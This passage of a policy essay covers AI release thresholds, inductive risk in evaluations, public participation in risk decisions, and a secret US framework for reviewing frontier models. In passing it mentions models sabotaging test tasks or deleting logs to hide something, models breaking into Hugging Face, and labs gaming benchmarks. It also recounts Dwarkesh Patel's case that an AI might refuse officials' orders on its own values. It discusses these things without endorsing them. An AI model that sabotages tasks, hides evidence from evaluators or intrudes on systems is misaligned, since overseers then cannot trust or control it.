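In the formula, holding a model back counts as neutral, which is open to dispute. If a rival would release something equally dangerous anyway, holding back prevents less harm and the threshold rises. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it changed its scaling policy in February. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. A lab that kept the whole benefit but would bear only a tenth of the loss would count the second panel's 99*B* as 9.9*B*. Its threshold would be about 9%, so it would release the model. Real labs share the benefits with their users, which makes the difference smaller, but most of the people a cyberattack would hurt have no share in the company's profits.

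### Choices inside the estimate

Jeffrey's advice assumes that scientists can assign a probability without weighing consequences along the way. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argues that often they cannot. Her main example is dioxins, industrial pollutants that promote cancer in rats. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study that American regulators came to rely on. A pathologist re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three readings gave different tumour counts for the same slides. The seven pathologists could not all agree, so they took majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

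When a chemical is tested on animals, a pathologist has to decide whether a borderline tissue slide shows cancer. Counting every borderline slide as cancer may lead to needless regulation, while counting none may leave the public exposed to a harmful chemical. Researchers normally deal with this by not telling pathologists which animals received the chemical. In one case, however, the pathologists could tell because the higher doses had visibly damaged the animals' livers.

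A stricter statistical standard also produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a larger or better study reduces both kinds of error, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, a rise of one percentage point in the cancer rate is undetectable. The chance that none of the 50 would develop an extra tumour is about 60% (0.99^50).

Tests of AI models have similar problems. A model that sabotages one task in a thousand has about a 60% chance of completing 500 test tasks without sabotaging any. An evaluator may also have to decide whether a model that deleted a log file was hiding something or made a mistake. The summary that reaches an executive or a minister will probably give a rate of misbehaviour but not how the evaluators classified the doubtful cases.

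Douglas argues that values can help to decide how much evidence is enough, but that they never count as evidence. It is sometimes hard for outsiders to tell whether a scientist has used values to decide how much evidence is enough or has treated them as evidence, which is a good reason to publish the doubtful cases along with the totals.

### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, depends on judgements of this kind. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines the policy's two thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it requires such safeguards during development too.

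"Sufficiently" takes the place of *B*/(*B* + *L*) but gives no number. A reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would accept a 3% chance of a severe cyberattack, or how it would weigh the attack against the model's possible benefits. The company's leaders set those values case by case.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. By announcing this without waiting for tests to confirm the capability, OpenAI risked a false alarm to avoid missing a real danger. Most people would probably approve of that choice, but another company could have looked at the same results and said that nobody had shown the model to be Critical.

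Capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the danger also depends on safeguards and on who uses the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers often leave out safety margins for errors in their assessments. They also tend to judge each risk separately and say little about the total. If a model posed five independent risks of 0.9% each, every one would fall below the second panel's 1% threshold, but the chance of at least one disaster would be about 4.4%.

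Publishing a threshold at least lets outsiders criticize it. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated AI research after readers said parts of its scaling policy were unclear. The company said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

### Mice, sheep and the limits of expert knowledge

Some questions about risk look scientific, but no practical experiment can answer them. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called them "trans-scientific" in a 1972 essay. His example was a very low dose of radiation that might raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Confirming this directly at the usual level of confidence would take about eight billion mice. Weinberg also counted the odds of a very rare reactor accident and questions of value as trans-scientific. He thought scientists had a duty to say where their science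 ended.

The second panel's 1% threshold may be trans-scientific too. A lab would need about 300 comparable releases without a disaster to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of disaster per release is below 1%. No lab has released that many frontier models, and each differs from the last. Evaluators can instead study the ways a disaster might happen, which is far better than guessing, but their estimate then depends on whether they have thought of the right ones.

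Experts can also make mistakes because they do not know the place their advice applies to. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain deposited radioactive caesium there from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. That June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep and said this would last about three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012. The scientists had expected the soil to bind the caesium, as lowland clay does. Instead, it stayed mobile in the acid peat of the hills, and the grass kept absorbing it.

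The farmers had no special knowledge of caesium, but they understood hills and sheep. Officials suggested keeping the flocks in the valleys, where the farmers knew the grass would soon run out. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open fells would do badly there and spoil the results, and the scientists later dropped the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that contamination had come from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, which had a serious fire in 1957. Officials confidently blamed Chernobyl, then conceded that about half of the caesium had come from other sources.

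Wynne concluded that the farmers' distrust was a reasonable response to experts who overstated their certainty and ignored local knowledge. This is one case, and it may not be typical, because a sociologist looking for expert failure had good reason to choose it. But it is easy to imagine AI developers making the same kind of mistake as the experts who applied an assumption about clay soil to peat. A lab might test a medical chatbot on tidy written questions and fail to anticipate, as a nurse would, how frightened patients would use it.

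Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, is more concerned with who frames the question. In a 2003 essay she contrasted "technologies of hubris", such as risk assessments presented as more predictive than they are, with "technologies of humility", her term for habits of asking how experts have framed a problem, who is vulnerable, who gains and loses, and how a society can learn from what happens. A 2023 article in The Conversation quotes her warning that science cannot give society the right answers if nobody asks the questions "people care about".

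The same article cites the Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the safety of genetic engineering in the 1970s with little public involvement. According to the article, broader participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have made today's gene therapies for sickle cell disease more affordable. The effect on the agenda is plausible, but the effect on prices is doubtful, because American drug prices have causes that a conference of biologists could not have removed. In a 2020 survey by the same authors, 64.6% of American adults wanted the public to have a say in how society applies science and technology.

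### Where public participation should stop

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, worried in 2002 that their field had argued so well for opening up technical decisions that it could no longer say how far to open them. If everybody's view counts equally on a technical question, expertise means nothing. Unlike many admirers of Wynne's study, they argued that the Cumbrian farmers were experts without certificates, so the case supports listening to people with relevant experience but provides little evidence about the general public.

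Collins and Evans therefore divide a decision into a technical phase, open to anyone with relevant expertise, and a political phase, open to everyone. On this view, a hobbyist who has spent years getting round chatbots' safeguards belongs in the technical phase of an AI safety decision, while a professor of physics may not.

Wynne and Jasanoff both replied to Collins and Evans in 2003 that somebody must first decide which question is the technical one. Officials in Cumbria treated the issue as the level of caesium in sheep, but the farmers also wanted to know whether they could trust the people measuring it. Collins and Evans can accept that the public should help frame the question and still deny that a vote can answer it. That seems right as far as it goes, but Douglas's rat liver example makes it hard to separate values cleanly from technical judgement, because the pathologists were weighing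 public health against industry's costs during the technical phase.

### "Democratising Risk" and its critics

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at Oxford and Cambridge, made the most direct attempt to apply such criticism to the study of catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk had tied itself to the values of a small group. They later published the argument as a book chapter under the same title (2024).

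"Democratising Risk" calls the dominant outlook in existential risk research the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines transhumanism, the view that enhanced or posthuman ways of living are valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the largest possible sum of wellbeing; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future can outweigh everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early definition of existential risk included a failure to reach "technological maturity". Under that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would fall into the same category as extinction.

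Cremer and Kemp offer several signs that few people share this outlook. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of its money. The surveys are weak evidence about AI safety researchers because neither sampled them. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they argue that relying on a single view is dangerous when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

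Cremer and Kemp are more persuasive about definitions. Writers after Bostrom, including Toby Ord, define existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term "potential", but leave the content of that potential to be decided in a period of reflection once humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to this potential without first defining it. They think Bostrom's older definition at least made its values explicit. Extinction is an easier case, since nearly every moral theory counts it as terrible.

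They propose treating the causes of a global catastrophe or human extinction as a separate question, which scientists can study without first settling how bad extinction would be or what an ideal society looks like. Researchers should state their moral and empirical assumptions, and follow climate science in examining people's exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard. The field should recruit people with different values and backgrounds, and deliberative assemblies and a wider pool of citizens should judge its policy proposals before governments act on them.

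Cremer's post about the paper, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, drew long replies from critics on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that funds much of this research. One commenter thought the paper covered too much and often supported its claims with only a citation or two. The commenter also said it gave little space to arguments for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. The authors replied that they were listing open questions, as a research agenda does, and that nobody else in the field had to answer every possible counterargument. The commenter complained that this left the point about future generations unanswered. That gap is serious because people who are not yet born cannot take part in an assembly.

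Others said the paper had misread the writers it criticised. It presents Bostrom as arguing for extreme surveillance, but his argument depended on a hypothesis he did not claim to know was true, and he discussed the dangers of such surveillance. The critics are right about what he wrote, though Cremer and Kemp have a point about how officials might read it, since the article appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Their complaint that the field rarely considers stopping dangerous technology is now out of date. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the organisations they list, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

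Cremer's post says that some senior scholars tried to stop the paper from being published because they feared losing funding. Several funders, among them the philosopher William MacAskill, responded that they welcomed criticism, and one said it would not count against the authors in his decisions. Nobody in the exchange showed that a funder had threatened anyone. But researchers who depend on a few donors may avoid offending them even if nobody threatens them, and the harms those donors worry about are then likely to be studied most.

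This matters less for AI than Cremer and Kemp suggest, at least for extinction. Someone who cares only about the roughly eight billion people alive today, and thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills them all, still faces an expected loss of 80 million lives. That figure doesn't depend on counting posthumans, but it does depend on the 1% estimate, which needs defending.

### Extinction or present harms

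Critics of extinction warnings often argue that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. A *Nature* editorial made this argument in 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price replies in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle also follows from the release formula.

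Price's principle explains why extinction belongs on the list of harms, but not whether warnings about it distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms stayed high, and participants rated those harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

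In the second experiment, however, existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Rudner noted in 1953 that there is nothing sacred about such cut-offs, and a researcher who worried more about missing a real distraction effect than about reporting a false one might have called this a finding. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which is a better reason than the p-value to discount the result.

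Experiments in which people read a few headlines once in 2024 cannot show the effects of years of coverage, or what happens inside governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That version of the criticism is harder to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether extinction talk caused the investment boom that critics blame on it, since ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm.

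The labs' own policies are a better place to look for an effect on institutions. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion from its framework to its rules on model behaviour and political campaigning. Anthropic's thresholds for catastrophic harm leave out unemployment. Neither choice proves neglect, because a company can handle different harms under different rules. But the companies chose which harms to include in these frameworks, and those harms can stop a release.

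The public might choose differently. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) had already advised campaigners to lead with everyday harms to win regulation. That may be good advice for a campaign, but willingness to act is a poor measure of how serious a harm is, because people can fight a data centre near their homes but most have no idea what they could do about extinction.

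## Secret safety reviews and the loss of outside checks

The labs publish their danger thresholds, but officials who think publication would help an attacker have a reason to keep theirs secret. If they do, fewer people can judge a decision, and most of those people took part in making it. If they make a mistake or do a company a favour, hardly anyone else can notice. Mistakes can therefore last a long time, even if the danger is real and everybody involved is honest.

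### Nuclear secrecy

In *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953), Dahl found that democratic processes did not work effectively for atomic policy. The decision to build the hydrogen bomb supports this finding. President Truman gave the order in January 1950 after a small circle of officials had debated it, mostly in secret. A committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer had advised against a crash programme, but its reasons stayed classified for more than twenty years.

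Secrecy also made it harder to find out whether the experts were right. In 1953 more than 4,000 sheep died after grazing downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that fallout had killed them, and the ranchers sued and lost. In 1982 the judge who had ruled against them decided that government lawyers and officials had deceived his court. An appeals court disagreed, and the charge remains disputed. Either way, the ranchers had depended heavily on measurements and experts controlled by the agency they were suing.

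Sterre van Buuren, a scholar of nuclear politics, separates the conflicts with democracy that are inherent in nuclear weapons from those that come from the strategies governments choose. A government could remove the second kind and keep its weapons. For example, a president who plans to launch missiles before incoming ones land has only minutes to decide, too little time to consult a legislature, but one who relies on submarines that can survive an attack could wait. The need to keep bomb designs secret is inherent, because no strategy would let a government publish them.

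The distinction also applies to AI. Any sensible policy would require secrecy for a working method of attacking a power grid, but the rules for reviewing a model can be published.

### Executive order 14409

President Trump signed executive order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order gave officials 60 days to produce a benchmark, a classified set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security led the design of the benchmark, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The threshold for a "covered frontier model" is also classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models reach it.

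Officials also had to write a framework for working with the labs. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that a developer may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order states that none of this is mandatory licensing.

The White House confirmed on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but would not say what was in it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials showed the document to those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have largely been working from memory. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is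 an incumbent advantage*, notes that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out.

Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people who were briefed, and some of it may be wrong. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day of the meeting, says a covered model is closed (its weights are not public), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Nobody had clearly defined the last two conditions. During the review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review.

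The framework doesn't cover models with public weights. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese models that most worry Washington. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the framework also has no procedure for telling the public about incidents caused by unreleased models. The gap was notable because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One source said the definition of a covered model came down to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

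### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, written for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he reasons that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the executive branch set the standards for a new model, decide who gets it early and choose when everybody else can have it.

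His main evidence is the sequence of events. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls made both models unavailable to the public for nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

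OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the White House was running a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot really decline once officials see a security risk. Conner's view has support on the right as well as the left. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the order in June as an involuntary approval system.

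This seems right about the pressure on the labs, though both of the main cases happened before officials finished the framework. OpenAI has since released Astra, the first model to reach its highest cyber risk threshold, so labs can evidently get approval. The word "licensing" is too generous in one respect, because someone refused an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, demand reasons and appeal, and nobody outside this process knows whether a lab could do any of these.

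Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries about what officials could do in secret. Before an election, they could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical. Nobody has shown that officials favoured anyone in this way, but this is only mildly reassuring because outsiders would need a list of the partners to check.

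Some advantages could arise without favouritism. Nolan reports that small labs fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". She also reports the opposite argument, that open developers face fewer obstacles while they catch up because they are exempt from review. Without the text, neither side can say how large the effect would be.

### The dispute over publication

The order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials also told the government's AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order.

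People who disagree about how much to regulate AI have objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally favours light regulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who wants more federal oversight, said the work belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for its criteria and the basis of the controls on Anthropic.

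In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In their letter, the Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that unaccountable control of such an important technology would damage public trust. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework before writing its own law. This is their most practical point, since legislators cannot easily improve on rules they have not read. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported later that week that the framework was still unpublished.

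Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal documents, and sued on 1 September. It wanted the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response came within weeks and ran to 132 pages, but almost all of the text was redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

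The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government refused that too. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official index of what it withheld:

- The framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government offers as the record of its legal authority.
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

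The government said that disclosure could gravely damage national security, that a law on sharing cybersecurity information protects some of the records, that the partners came from companies' confidential customer lists, and that presidents need private advice. Some of this is reasonable. Publicly naming a hospital or bank that holds an unreleased hacking model could make that institution a target for thieves.

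The reasons for withholding the framework are weaker. The national security exemption covers only classified information, but in August an official defended the secrecy by saying that unclassified material need not be public. Officials may have classified the framework later, or parts of it may have been classified from the start. Even so, the law requires them to release any part they can reasonably separate, and they claimed that none of the 60 pages contained such a part. It is also odd to protect the legal authority as advice. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that agencies could not use the exemption for internal advice to hide the rules they actually apply. That precedent may not help Protect Democracy much if a judge accepts the security claim or agrees that a voluntary framework is not a rule.

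Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims in the court papers it reviewed in early November. As far as is publicly known, the framework was still unpublished at the start of December. Information requests are also slow. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, long enough for a government to finish five 30-day reviews.

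The record since June is mostly bad by the test for authoritarian drift. Government review adds a check on the labs, which could previously release a dangerous model on their own judgement. But releases used to depend mainly on policies that the labs had published, and may now depend on rules that the public cannot read. The Commerce Department also used a power meant to control exports to take models away from Americans. Congress or a later president could still reverse all of this, but members of Congress would first have to learn what the rules are.

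### Weaknesses in cryptography

The strongest case for secrecy came on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

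Most people would want the method kept secret. The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind the affected cryptographic algorithms, so organisations will have to replace them, which can take years. If the method were published, criminals and foreign spies could get it long before that work was finished. Organisations can also protect themselves without knowing the method, by moving to the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own move forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Moving early is expensive, which makes their account of the weaknesses easier to believe.

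The secrecy caused confusion within days. On 2 December the NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

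The joint statement cleared up some of the confusion by disclosing a little more, but it left unclear whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. Someone at a lab or an agency presumably knows, and could make a fortune by trading on that knowledge. There is no evidence that anyone has, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

They also have to trust that the public faces no immediate threat. Both companies benefit from looking powerful and responsible, and the NSA may want to use a weakness as well as repair it. Its history includes examples of both. In the 1970s it helped strengthen a national encryption standard against an attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. In the 2000s it promoted a random number generator that researchers soon suspected contained a back door, and the federal standards agency withdrew its support in 2014. When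 each standard came out, outsiders could not easily have told whether the NSA had made it safer.

The Record (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was valid and also saw no immediate threat. The agency does not answer to the US president or the labs' shareholders, so its confirmation is a useful second opinion. An academic's would be more useful, because the agency is part of GCHQ, which also breaks codes and works closely with the NSA.

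### Secret methods and secret rules

Attackers could use a method for breaking encryption. It is much harder to see how they could use a rule that says who reviews a model, for how long, and how a company can appeal. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose each person who reads a document has a probability *q* of noticing a particular flaw in it and a probability *l* of leaking it. If *n* people read it independently,

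$$P(\text{flaw missed})=(1-q)^n,\qquad P(\text{leak})=1-(1-l)^n$$

Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw (*q*) and a 0.5% chance of leaking the document (*l*). Five readers would miss the flaw 59% of the time, with a 2.5% chance of a leak. Fifty readers would miss it only 0.5% of the time, but the chance of a leak would rise to about 22%. That risk might be far too high if the document describes a way to break the internet's cryptography. Leaking a seven-page set of procedures would do little harm, so almost every extra reader is a gain. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of the White House's consultation, since companies with similar interests tend to overlook the same flaws.

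Hiding some of the rules can be justified. A lab that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape review. Publishing the exact threshold would let a lab stop just short of it, and might show foreign governments what the NSA can measure. These are good reasons to keep the benchmark's questions secret, and fair ones to keep the threshold secret. But the order lets officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate", so the labs, which have the most to gain from gaming the tests, are the outsiders most likely to learn it. Aya Ibrahim points out in the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot judge whether the tests are any good.

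American regulators already disclose only part of similar security information about nuclear power plants. They publish a general description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand, but not the details that would help someone plan one.

The government's handling of software flaws is an even closer precedent. For years the NSA kept secret a serious flaw in Windows. Hackers obtained its attack code, and in May 2017 other attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. That November the White House published the rules by which agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The rules name the agencies that take part and list what they must consider, but decisions about particular flaws can stay secret. The White House could publish the AI framework in the same way, without the names of partners or the benchmark. The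 software rules don't guarantee good decisions, but because they are public, critics can argue about whether the right agencies take part.

### Oversight by people with clearance

The United States has let legislators, judges and inspectors general examine secrets kept from the public, with mixed results.

Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 and gave it a legal right to full and current information. Its eighteen members had their own expert staff and substantial power. But they became some of the nuclear programme's keenest supporters, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977, partly because of that closeness. If only a small group of legislators knew about AI safety reviews, they could likewise become supporters of the work they oversee, especially if the labs and agencies supplied most of their information.

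Cleared legislators can also know about a problem without being able to do much about it. In 2011, senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall began warning that the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but they could not say what the interpretation was. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Although more than a dozen judges on a closed court had approved the programme, within two years an appeals court found that the law did not authorise it, and Congress voted to end it.

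That court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, normally hears only from the government. It approved nearly 34,000 surveillance applications between 1979 and 2012 and turned down 11. The court is less lenient than these figures suggest, because its judges often demand changes before approving an application. In one three-month period of 2013, about a quarter of applications changed substantially. But a judge who hears only one side has trouble spotting what that side leaves out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four court-approved applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

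Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, have the best record of the three in these examples. They can read the files and interview the people who wrote them. They are also vulnerable to dismissal. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. An inspector general for AI reviews would need staff who can test a model, and protection from the president whose officials the office investigates.

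Ordinary courts can also examine secret documents, but they don't have to. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. The justices did not read the report. Decades later a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which contained a good deal about poor maintenance and little about the secret equipment on board. Another court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that even ordinary details about a bomber might once have seemed sensitive. A judge in the Protect Democracy case could at least read the seven pages in private before ruling on them.

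Delayed publication would let outsiders check the insiders later, and officials who expect it have a reason to behave. But most classified American records normally become public automatically only after 25 years, which is much too long for AI. A review written in 2026 would come out in 2051, when its authors would probably have retired. Anthropic and OpenAI have not promised any date for publishing how they found the weaknesses in cryptography. They could promise to publish once the affected algorithms have been replaced, though hospitals and small banks will probably need longer than the two labs to replace them.

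## How safety and emergency powers can be turned against critics

Officials who cite a grave danger to justify secrecy can also cite it to justify new powers. Most such powers depend on words like "threat" and "risk", and whoever applies them must judge which people and companies fit. Someone who merely disagrees with the government can then look like part of the danger. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to drop two safety limits on its models, and two American courts reached opposite conclusions about the label.

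### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In what political scientists call securitisation, a speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, such as a nation or its army, faces a threat to its existence and that ordinary procedure is too slow to save it. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can break rules that would normally apply, for instance by acting in secret or without a hearing. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has only attempted securitisation. Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, coined the term and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

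Securitisation theory applies whether or not the threat is real, so a government could securitise an approaching asteroid and an imaginary plot in the same way. Wæver usually preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can argue about them, but he did not think this was always possible. Critics complain that the theory is vague about who the audience is, since it might be voters, legislators, judges or the officials who carry out an order.

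In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They may be right about the danger, and few extraordinary measures followed at the time. But a government that later wanted such measures could quote the statement to justify them.

### Dwarkesh Patel on vague terms

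People who want AI regulated often speak of "catastrophic risk" or "autonomy risk", the danger that a model acts outside human control. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, fears that a later government could use such terms to punish an AI that refuses unlawful or immoral orders. He made this argument in *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (11 March 2026). *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a summary by Web Directions, describes the terms as a tool for power-hungry leaders.

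Suppose officials tell a model to list everyone who attended a peaceful protest, and it refuses because its developer trained it to respect political freedom. The officials could call the refusal an autonomy risk, because the model disobeyed its user, and order the developer to retrain it. Safety researchers want people to be able to correct a model that misbehaves, but a government could use the same power to change a model that had behaved well. Patel therefore asks whom an AI should obey: its developer, its user, the law or its own sense of right and wrong.

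Legislators have a legitimate reason to use broad terms. Amodei wrote in June that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks from AI would take or how best to test for them, so detailed laws might have missed the real dangers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he asked in the same essay for a legal power to block dangerous AI. Patel worries about this sort of power, but a statute can define it narrowly. California's 2025 law on frontier models counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and a refusal to list protesters would not meet that definition.

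Patel's argument also has a weakness as a case against AI safety laws in general, because the Pentagon did not need such a law to punish Anthropic. It used two laws on government purchasing. This supports his point about vague terms but suggests that a country without AI safety laws is no better protected.

### The contract dispute

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The Department of War is the government's current name for the Department of Defense.) She notes that most of the facts are undisputed.

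American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic let them do things it forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. For about two years the Pentagon raised no security concern about these limits. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after an 18-month investigation, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

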